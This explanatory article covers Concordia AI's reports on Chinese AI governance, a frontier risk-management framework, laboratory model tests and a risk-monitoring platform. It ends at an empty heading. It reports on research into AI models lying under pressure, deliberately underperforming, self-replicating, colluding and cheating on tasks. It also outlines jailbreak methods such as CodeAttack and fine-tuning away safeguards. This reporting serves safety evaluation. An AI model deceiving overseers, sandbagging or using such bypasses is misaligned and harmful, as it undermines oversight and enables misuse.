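# Concordia AI's reports on frontier AI safety and Chinese AI governance

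## Concordia AI and its first surveys of AI safety in China, 2023–2024

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing social enterprise that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Since October 2023 the organisation has published *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of English-language surveys of Chinese regulation, research and opinion. It later wrote a framework for managing the risks of advanced models with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and built a platform that scores such models for severe risks.

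Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI governance, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2023), a contributor's biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. The organisation was previously called Concordia Consulting, and its web address still used that name when the first survey came out. Before it wrote surveys, it ran a lecture series in China on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want) and translated alignment writing into Chinese to publicise the lectures.

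Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists three lines of work: advice inside China, building up technical safety research, and international cooperation. In its advisory work, the organisation is deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a government-backed industry body. It builds up technical research through a fellowship programme and events such as a full-day forum in June 2023 at the conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed lab. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both spoke there, according to *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The surveys belong mostly to the international work.

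### What the surveys cover

The surveys cover "frontier AI", which Concordia AI defines as the most capable general-purpose models, as well as narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. In 2024 the general-purpose category included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and anything more advanced, but not GPT-3. The definition also excluded narrow systems that the organisation considered low-risk, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

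The rest of the scope is harder to define because the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety (preventing harm from AI) and AI security (protecting AI systems against attack and theft). Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security" when the context does not show which the author meant. The choice of translation can affect how a policy is read. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national priorities, called for oversight systems for 人工智能安全. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the year 2024, points out that the official English translation used "safety", whereas translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security".

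The surveys leave out most of the security half, namely theft of model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work), data security, and the physical protection of development sites. They keep the topics that belong to both halves, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and robustness against inputs crafted to make a model misbehave. They also leave out military AI. Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the surveys, explained in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a Carnegie Council podcast interview with Ng and Tse, that military applications were somewhat outside the team's expertise.

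### The October 2023 survey

Concordia AI timed the first State report to come out on 23 October 2023, nine days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over the summer, British experts and policymakers had debated whether the summit should involve China, and Concordia AI argued publicly that it should. Tse told the Carnegie Council that Chinese specialists followed European legislation and OpenAI's safety work daily, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about China. The team expected to write about 50 pages and ended up with around 160. It also consulted experts in China to check that the text matched their understanding. The report found more Chinese activity than outsiders expected, a finding that should be read with Concordia AI's advocacy in mind.

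The report covers six subjects. On international governance, the main development was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced five days earlier. Concordia AI saw the initiative's language on keeping AI under human control and on misuse by terrorists as possible common ground with other countries, but warned that China strongly preferred to hold such talks under the United Nations. On technical research, it found at least thirteen notable Chinese labs publishing safety work. Most of their alignment research used variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Some labs had built safety tests for Chinese models, but these did not focus on dangerous capabilities.

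Expert opinion had moved fastest. A few Chinese scientists had voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, but they were exceptions. By 2023 several had signed international open letters on the subject, and major Chinese conferences debated it at length. Companies lagged behind: many had issued fairly general ethics principles since 2018, and the evaluations they disclosed mostly concerned truthfulness and toxic content. Concordia AI could say little about public opinion because the available polls were old, small or vague. They weakly suggested that people in China expected more benefit than harm from AI. One survey found that both the public and AI scholars saw an existential risk in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with broad human-level abilities) but still wanted it developed.

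The survey's central argument, made under its sixth subject, domestic regulation, is that China had already built tools for controlling AI that officials could use to address frontier risks, though they had not designed them for that purpose.

### How the tools work, and whether they could be turned

The oldest of these tools is the algorithm registry. Rules issued in 2021 required certain providers of recommendation algorithms, which decide which videos or products a user sees, to file their systems with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator for online content and data. Further rules extended this requirement to "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media) in 2022 and to generative AI in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the registry as a government repository of information on how algorithms work (2023) and later called it a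 cornerstone of China's regulatory regime (2024). Concordia AI reported that companies had registered at least 117 generative AI products by March 2024, beginning with chatbots such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

A provider whose service could sway or mobilise public opinion must assess its security before filing. In October 2023 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafted specific tests for generative AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, the draft lists 31 risks in five categories, including content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination and commercial violations. Testers check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. They then put 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. In practice the process came to resemble licensing. Drawing on a Chinese consultancy and other analysts, Concordia AI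 reported that regulators get access to the model before its release and that both the provincial and the national cyberspace authority must approve it.

Ethics review works at an earlier stage. In October 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments finalised a trial system, in force from 1 December, for research in ethically sensitive fields, biotechnology and medicine as well as AI. An institution doing such research must set up a committee of at least seven members. The committee examines the purpose of a project, its ethical risks, the plans for reducing them, and the training of the people involved. For a short list of applications its approval is not enough, and local or ministerial authorities must arrange an independent expert review before development begins. As Concordia AI summarised it, the list included three kinds of AI:

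- human-machine integrations that strongly affect emotions and health
- algorithms able to mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health

The last item could cover a great deal, depending on how officials read it.

In a talk published in *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) uses biological weapons as an example of how regulators could apply these tools to frontier risks. Developers already have to assess their own models when they register. If regulators came to worry that a model could help someone build such a weapon, they could add that question to the assessment without a new law or agency. The registry's history supports this, since the CAC extended it from recommendation feeds to deepfakes and then to chatbots within two years. In August 2023, legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took a similar approach in an unofficial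 draft of a national AI law, which built on the registry. Concordia AI explained in its analysis of the draft that developers would need a government permit for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses, and that to get one they would need staff who understood human supervision of AI.

The argument has weak points, though. A pass mark of 90% allows a hundred bad answers in a thousand, which may be workable for offensive content but makes no sense for instructions on growing a pathogen, where one accurate answer could be too many. Regulators would have to devise a different kind of test and find people able to grade it. The registry also covers only services offered to the public. Concordia AI itself noted that the CAC, in finalising the generative AI rules in July 2023, appeared to remove unreleased research, and possibly internal business use, from their scope. A developer could therefore train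 a dangerous model and use it in-house without filing anything. Ethics review is the only one of the three tools that covers the research phase, but its workings were the least visible, and by May 2024 Concordia AI had found little new information on how companies and institutes carried it out.

The standards committee, TC260, was inconsistent in how it treated frontier risks. In its final document of February 2024, it told providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with weapons, but it set no tests for them. The first draft of a national standard based on that document, in May, did not specify those risks. In September the committee published a governance framework that discussed them at length. Ng thought it remained to be seen how much of this would reach the final standards. As of late 2024, China had the governance system that Concordia AI described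 in 2023, and the officials who ran it had begun to name frontier risks but were not yet testing for them.

### The May 2024 edition and its count of papers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, that momentum on AI safety was coming not only from regulation but also from labs and researchers, especially at Peking and Tsinghua universities. The second State report, a deck of 107 slides dated 14 May 2024, quantified this momentum.

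1. Staff collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution.
2. They kept only research on frontier models, primarily large models or AI models for science.
3. They sorted the papers by research direction, adapting categories from the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks: alignment, robustness, "systemic safety" (wider dangers such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse) and monitoring. Monitoring includes tests for hazardous abilities and also interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
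4. For each paper they noted the last two or three names in the list of authors, on the assumption that these people had guided the work. They called them "anchor" authors.
5. A research group counted as "key" if at least one of its members was an anchor author on three or more of the papers.

Output averaged about 6 papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the next six, for a total of roughly 130. Alignment was the most popular research direction. Some papers dealt directly with severe risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, for instance, included questions on biological harm and cyberattacks, and a team at Tianjin University tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness".

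The count more than doubled within a year, but some of the growth may come from researchers changing which models they studied, not from more of them caring about safety. Because of the second step, a researcher who moved from the robustness of small image classifiers to that of chatbots would be counted as doing new frontier safety research. Concordia AI acknowledged that this filter also excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, and gave this as part of the reason it found so little interpretability research. "Chinese" was also loosely defined, since the key groups included Microsoft Research Asia and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States.

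The number of key groups, by contrast, fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11. This does not indicate a decline, because the totals are not comparable. The 2023 list had a much lower bar for inclusion, while the new rule required three frontier papers over the past year. Five groups were dropped because they had published too little relevant work, and two Tsinghua groups were merged into one entry because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both. Four groups were added, including the ByteDance team and Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab. Concordia AI reported that the database had 24 key groups by December 2024, though it also covered seven more months, which gave researchers longer to reach three papers.

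Concordia AI also tried to judge quality. It checked whether each group's anchor authors had won or come close to a best-paper award at one of nine leading machine learning conferences, or ranked in the top 2% of their field in a citation ranking by Stanford researchers. Eight of the eleven groups had someone who met at least one of these criteria. Such honours reflect a whole career, often in other branches of AI, so they are weak evidence of the safety papers' quality. Concordia AI called the measures "incomplete and lagging" and told readers to look at the papers.

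One paper in the deck shows Concordia AI's close ties to the field it was surveying. CodeAttack, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, rewrites a harmful request as a programming task. It got past the safeguards of all eight models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, more than 80% of the time. Two of the paper's authors had been Concordia AI fellows in 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*.

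### What was missing in 2024

Concordia AI had little information about companies' internal governance, which it called "largely a black box". The technical paper for DeepSeek-V2 named alignment with human values as a goal but reported no safety benchmark results. Shanghai AI Laboratory claimed to have a new training method to counter reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers want, but gave no measure of whether the method worked. An executive at Ant Group, the payments company, said that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Concordia AI could not verify this, but noted as partial support that Ant employees were the lead authors of a new international standard on testing the security of language models. Tencent and Alibaba had published reports that discussed frontier risks in some depth, which Concordia AI had not seen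 major Chinese labs do before.

Like the security reviews, the standards mostly tested content and data. AIIA's safety benchmark did check for two aspects of what it termed AI consciousness, "appealing for rights" and "anti-humanity tendencies", but these don't measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. China issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the six months before May 2024.

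Polling had not improved. The one new relevant survey, by the news outlet The Paper in March 2024, found that 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. The result provides almost no evidence about Chinese opinion as a whole, because more than two thirds of respondents were under 35 and it was unclear what "loss of control" meant in the question.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and it held its first government talks on AI with the United States in Geneva on the day the report came out. But much of the groundwork for such agreements happens in unofficial dialogues between scholars and former officials, sometimes with serving officials present. Concordia AI found eight such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Most participants came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or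 people from industry, and only two of the dialogues dealt mainly with frontier safety. One of these two was the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At its Beijing meeting in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five "red lines" for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception.

### Work in Chinese

Concordia AI wrote its English surveys for foreigners and published separately for readers in China. According to Concordia AI, it released a Chinese-language report on the risks, safety and governance of frontier large models on 29 October 2023, six days after the first State report, during a session Tse moderated at a Boao Forum for Asia event. In spring 2024 it was working through AIIA with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry,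 to collect examples of good practice in frontier safety from Chinese companies and universities. Because the companies disclosed so little, Concordia AI might have learned more from such a collection than from the companies' published papers.

It also co-wrote a report on the responsible open-sourcing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Open-sourcing here means publishing a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In autumn 2023 a team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, had found that a hundred malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor were enough to remove the safeguards from open models while leaving them otherwise useful. Legal scholars were still leaning towards leniency. A second unofficial draft of the AI law, which Zhang Linghan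 of China University of Political Science and Law led in March 2024, dropped the negative list and exempted free, open-source models altogether. Concordia AI reported that in the same month Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, supported open-source development, provided that every future model first passed a safety or security certification.

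## The 2025 survey and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Concordia AI published its third State report in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai with strong political backing. The report covers May 2024 to June 2025, according to *Special Edition*, Concordia AI's newsletter issue on the conference. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework ("the Framework") there, a set of procedures for companies that build general-purpose models. Concordia AI also published a survey of AI safety in Singapore that month.

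### Enforcement and company promises by mid-2025

The first State report had argued that Chinese officials could use their existing tools to address frontier risks. How well this works depends on enforcement. The 2025 edition described enforcement by the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry as "campaign-style" and "selective and uneven", as quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China. Under campaign-style enforcement, officials crack down when the leadership makes something a priority and do less at other times. A model that could help someone build a weapon might be released between crackdowns. The essay adds that local officials may shield AI companies that bring growth and prestige, much as some provinces under-reported air pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

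China was not close to passing a national AI law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the legislative plans published by the State Council and the National People's Congress in May 2025 kept the subject on the agenda but did not prioritise it. *AI Safety in China #19* reported that plans for technical standards had begun to include frontier risks by early 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, said that China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, along with its voluntary standards, gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. However, labels and incident reports mostly help after a model is in use.

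Some people close to government voiced more serious worries. At WAIC, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that humans might be unable to predict or control AI that directs its own training. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), warned that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT evaluates models and helps write standards, so Yu's view could affect what companies have to test.

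Companies had promised more than in 2024 but still disclosed little. In December 2024, 17 of them signed commitments, promoted by CAICT, to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models and advance frontier safety research. The July 2025 update extended the research promise to preventing risks "in frontier fields", without defining those risks, and added a promise to take part in international exchanges. Five more companies signed. CAICT and its partner alliance also put summaries of 43 common practices online, but Concordia AI found them too generic to give much insight into any one company. A company could sign the commitments without naming the dangers it would test for or the test result that would make it hold back a model. The Framework is an attempt to specify both.

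### How the Framework works

The framework is based on the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, first presented at WAIC in 2024. Zhou proposed that safety should keep pace with capability, so that a system plotted on a graph of the two moves along a 45-degree line, with yellow and red lines as warnings. In 2025 Zhou added a five-level scale of AI ability with matching safety standards. The "law" is a policy slogan, and developers need something more concrete to act on, because safety and capability have no common unit and the angle depends on how one draws the axes.

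The Framework provides this in six stages. The authors released version 2.0 in July 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a companion document that Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, explain how the stages work in that version:

1. In risk identification, the developer works out which severe harms its model could contribute to, for example by tracing how a particular attacker might use it.
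2. It then sets thresholds. Red lines are outcomes it will not accept, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is getting close to one.
3. Risk analysis finds out whether the model has crossed a yellow line. The developer does this before development and again before deployment, and keeps monitoring afterwards.
4. In risk evaluation, it uses the results to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
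5. Mitigation means taking the measures that the zone calls for, then reassessing, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Governance covers the people who make sure all this happens, such as risk committees and review boards.

A green-zone model poses manageable risk, and its developer can deploy it routinely with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red-zone model must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

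The authors sort risks into four domains, which the website of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines by where the threat comes from:

- Misuse risks come from malicious people who exploit a model's abilities.
- Loss of control risks come from a model's own tendency to undermine control. They include a gradual weakening of human oversight as well as active resistance by the AI.
- Accident risks come from operator error or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others.
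- Systemic risks come from a mismatch between widely used AI and existing institutions, beyond the dangers that any single model poses.

Tse and colleagues list five areas for which version 2.0 specifies red lines: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. None of these belongs to the accident or systemic domain. The omission is understandable, since testing one model can't reveal much about harm that arises from how a whole society uses AI, but it leaves developers with no clear point at which to stop for half of the taxonomy.

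Developers use E-T-C analysis to decide where to set the red and yellow lines. E is the deployment environment, which covers where the model runs, who uses it, which laws apply and who can oversee it. T is the threat source that could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a misaligned model or a careless operator. C is the enabling capability, which makes the harm possible when no extra safeguards are in place. Developers should look hardest for "bottleneck" capabilities, whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen. A concrete scenario that combines E, T and C is a yellow line, and the unacceptable outcome it could lead to is the red line.

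### A worked example

For a developer worried about biological weapons, the red line, in simplified form, is a model that gives a non-expert the practical help needed to cause mass casualties. The threat source is someone with bad intentions and basic training who has never got difficult experiments to work. Much of the theory is already in textbooks and papers, so the bottleneck is probably the practical skill of working out why an experiment failed. The developer therefore tests whether the model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also looks at the deployment environment, because a service that verifies its users' identities and can close their accounts gives this person fewer chances than an anonymous one.

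If the model is no more useful than a textbook, it is in the green zone. If it can troubleshoot about as well as an experienced biologist, it has crossed a yellow line. The developer can still offer it, but must check customers' identities, limit the model's inputs and outputs, and oversee where others deploy it. If the attack would remain plausible even with these measures, the model is in the red zone and the developer has to stop.

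Assigning a model to a risk zone from its test results is difficult because a high score on protocol questions shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not that a novice could act on its advice in a real laboratory. Testing this directly by having someone try to make a weapon would be irresponsible, so someone has to judge how well the score predicts what a novice could do.

### The laboratory's tests

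Shanghai AI Laboratory applied this method to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report released alongside the Framework. Unlike the Framework, which is joint work, the report is the laboratory's own, though Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to it. Weibing Wang, one of the report's 36 authors, is also listed as a Concordia AI contributor to the 2026 companion.

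The laboratory tested 18 language models that were available by 10 July 2025. They came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none were the laboratory's own. Those whose size was public ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Thirteen had published weights ("open-weight" models) and five were proprietary. The laboratory chose the set to compare large models with small ones, newer versions with older ones, and standard models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It first measured general ability on 12 benchmarks, then ran tests in seven risk areas.

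| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; going from a vulnerability to a working attack without help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and whether the model refuses to share it | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
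| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Seeming to pursue the developer's goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
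| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line in any area. But the laboratory could not say with confidence which zone the models were in for biology and chemistry, and wrote that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. The Framework has no zone for "unknown", and a cautious developer would treat such a model as yellow. The laboratory gave no zone for collusion because it is a systemic risk, which one cannot judge from a model's capability alone. The test for AI research and development was for hidden goals, so a pass is little evidence about whether a model could speed up AI research on its own.

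The trend is more worrying than the zones, because safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newly released models. Under the AI-45° Law, safety should have risen as the models became more capable.

In February 2026, the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It reassessed five of the seven areas, using more complex cyber attack scenarios and testing how well newly released models could persuade other models. For AI research and development, it examined what it calls "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it expands its memory and tools. This is a more realistic test for systems that work alone on long tasks. The laboratory also tested countermeasures and reported that they worked, whereas the 2025 version had mainly identified problems. The five areas did not include biological and chemical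 risks, where the laboratory had been least sure of its answer. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced Concordia AI's own Risk Monitor, a platform that covers these risks and tracks models from 15 developers.

### When anyone can download the model

In the 2025 survey, most of the 18 models fell in the yellow zone for persuasion. Only five of the 18 were proprietary, so several of the yellow-zone models must have been open-weight. The Framework calls for controlled deployment of models in this zone, but the developers of the open-weight ones had already given up that control by releasing the weights.

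The companion document that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 covers models whose weights are public. Tse and colleagues point out that identity checks, content restrictions and oversight of deployment all require the developer to control access to the model. Once the weights are public, one capable team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for users who lack the skill to do it themselves.

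Developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make from it. Before release, they should try to remove its safeguards themselves through further training, because ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on what it could do. Because an open-weight model is exposed to a wider range of attackers (T) and a looser environment (E), a given capability should count as dangerous at a lower level than in a proprietary model.

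The companion adds a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For instance, a model with biological knowledge is less dangerous if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. This test makes sense for a service offered in one country, but it is harder to apply to a model that people everywhere can download, because the developer has to decide which society's resilience to count.

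The requirements for each zone also change. A developer can release a green-zone model in full if maliciously modified versions would also be acceptable. A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or staged release, perhaps to vetted researchers first. A red-zone model should not be released. If a developer discovers the danger only after release, it cannot take the model back and has to rely on others to limit the damage.

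Most of the protection has to come earlier. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a skill the model never learned. Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing information. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model have done worse. Researchers have undone some of them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

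The companion does not cover loss of control or systemic risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes them worse. Leaving out loss of control seems hasty, since nobody can recall or switch off every copy of an open-weight model that turns out to behave badly.

### Who decides, and who is bound

The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all four factors together instead of setting a test for each, and they do not specify how much lower the thresholds should be, so two competent teams could choose different zones from the same scores. They also acknowledge that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models, that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that responsibility is unsettled when someone modifies a model and causes harm. The laboratory called its own red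 and yellow lines "preliminary".

The developer normally makes the decision through its own committees, and it also loses money if it has to withhold a model. However, the companion calls for a third-party audit when an open-weight release would exceed the best proprietary models. It calls for standardised evaluations when a model would only match them, and for less when a model is weaker.

Western frameworks have similar weaknesses, but the companies that write them are making promises about their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), and at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Most focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour. The *International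 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added manipulation, misalignment or autonomous replication in 2025. These additions bring them closer to the Framework's list, though its accident and systemic domains are still unusual. Companies differ in how they define their thresholds and in how much margin they leave before reaching one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero for justifying its omission of risks such as manipulation and loss of control, and zero for procedures to look for unknown risks. The Framework is broader than many of these documents, but outsiders can't hold any company to it as they can hold Anthropic or OpenAI to what it has published.

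The Framework is not binding. Concordia AI presented it as a guideline, and neither of the organisations behind it is a regulator. No Chinese developer is known to have adopted it as company policy. Some Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments, a 2024 international pledge to publish frameworks for severe risks, but none had fulfilled the pledge, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

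Z.AI has come closest. Three of its staff helped write the companion, although its recommendations don't bind the company. When Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it cited dual-use risks (people could use the model's abilities for harm as well as good) and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access, and published the full weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. This matches the companion's procedure for the yellow zone, but the release came three months before the companion and doesn't show that Z.AI was following the Framework. Staging also only delays full access. Once the weights were published, anyone could download GLM-5.3, so by then the model had to be safe enough for a full release.

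## The risk monitor and the 2026 survey

The Framework leaves most testing to developers. In late 2025 Concordia AI launched an external check, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform ("the Risk Monitor"). Concordia AI argued that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and lack independent verification, and that one-off tests by outsiders can't show whether risks are rising or falling. The Risk Monitor tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

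At launch, the risk monitor covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It left out persuasion and manipulation, although Shanghai AI Laboratory had put most models in the yellow zone for that area a few months earlier.

### How the scoring works

The Risk Monitor gives each model two scores per domain, based on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The Capability Score measures how much the model knows or can do that would help someone cause harm. In cyber offence, for example, one benchmark tests knowledge of attacks and another uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system. The Safety Score measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its safeguards) and is honest. The Risk Index combines the two scores, so the models with the highest index are capable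 and poorly safeguarded.

Concordia AI also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Here are three invented models with invented scores out of 100:

| Invented model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | Yes, because no model is more capable |
| B | 60 | 40 | Yes, because A is more capable but also safer |
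| C | 50 | 70 | No, because B is more capable and less safe |

Being on the frontier doesn't necessarily reflect badly on a model. The most capable model is always on it, so Model A is there even though it has the best safeguards of the three, and the model to worry about is Model B.

The Risk Index depends on how much weight capability gets relative to safety, whereas the frontier does not. Under one invented rule, which multiplies capability by the share of safety points a model misses, Model A gets 8, C gets 15 and B gets 36. Under another, which subtracts half the safety score from capability, C gets 15, A gets 35 and B gets 40. B has the highest risk both times, but A moves from lowest to second highest. A small difference in the index between two models therefore means little unless it persists when the formula changes.

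### The first edition

In the first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI reported that the highest Risk Index any model had reached so far had risen over the past year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These percentages are a poor guide to the typical model, because this maximum can't fall and one badly safeguarded release is enough to raise it.

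Risk trends differed by developer. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in every domain. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

Other groups' tests partly support the result for GPT and Claude. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four newer models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Opus 4.5 also had the lowest score on a separate risk index described in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

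The capability results look solid. The top score rose in one year from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of cyberattack knowledge, from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and from 25 to 40 on the capture-the-flag exercises. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, the likely bottleneck for someone trying to make a bioweapon, and two beat them at planning cloning experiments. In chemistry, scores rose only slightly and differed little between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much the same in its own tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing and troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and they started completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025.

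But when a benchmark's top score is already 91.7, a much more dangerous model could score only slightly higher. Developers may also have trained on public test questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate the scores. The security company Gray Swan avoids this second problem in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a rival set of public results, by writing its own test questions and keeping them private, but this means outsiders can't inspect them.

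### Refusals and honesty

The safety half is harder to measure. For biology, Concordia AI used two benchmarks that measure how often a model refuses harmful questions. On one, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the time. On the other, only 15% did, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Many models were clearly poorly safeguarded, but how poorly depends on the benchmark. In chemistry, 30% of models refused more than 80% of the time, with minimal improvement over the year.

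A refusal rate also imperfectly measures protection against a determined attacker, who can rephrase a refused question. Concordia AI partly addressed this by including a benchmark of 31 jailbreak methods, on which only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80.

Gray Swan reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, which was 1.4% for chemical weapons questions put to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 50 tries. A benchmark that tests only the model can't measure whether the provider would notice and close the account before the attacker made that many.

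One of the safety benchmarks for loss of control was MASK, which tests honesty. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI reasoned that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions to the people overseeing it, and called honesty a proxy and an early warning indicator. The test can't support a much stronger claim, because a model that lies in a test conversation may never resist a shutdown, and one that answers truthfully may still do things its user didn't want when it works alone for hours. The 50% rise in loss of control was the largest of the four, but I would trust it least as a measure of loss of control itself.

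Gray Swan tests behaviour more directly by recording how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs.

In the first edition, Concordia AI found that reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. This matters more than its finding that reasoning models made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier. The second finding largely follows from the first, since any group with more capability and equal safety will tend to fill the frontier.

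Concordia AI also found that open-weight and proprietary models were similar on both scores, with two exceptions. Open-weight models scored notably lower in biology, and the models at the very top of the capability range were mostly proprietary. Equal Safety Scores don't imply equal risk, because anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals.

### The 2026 editions

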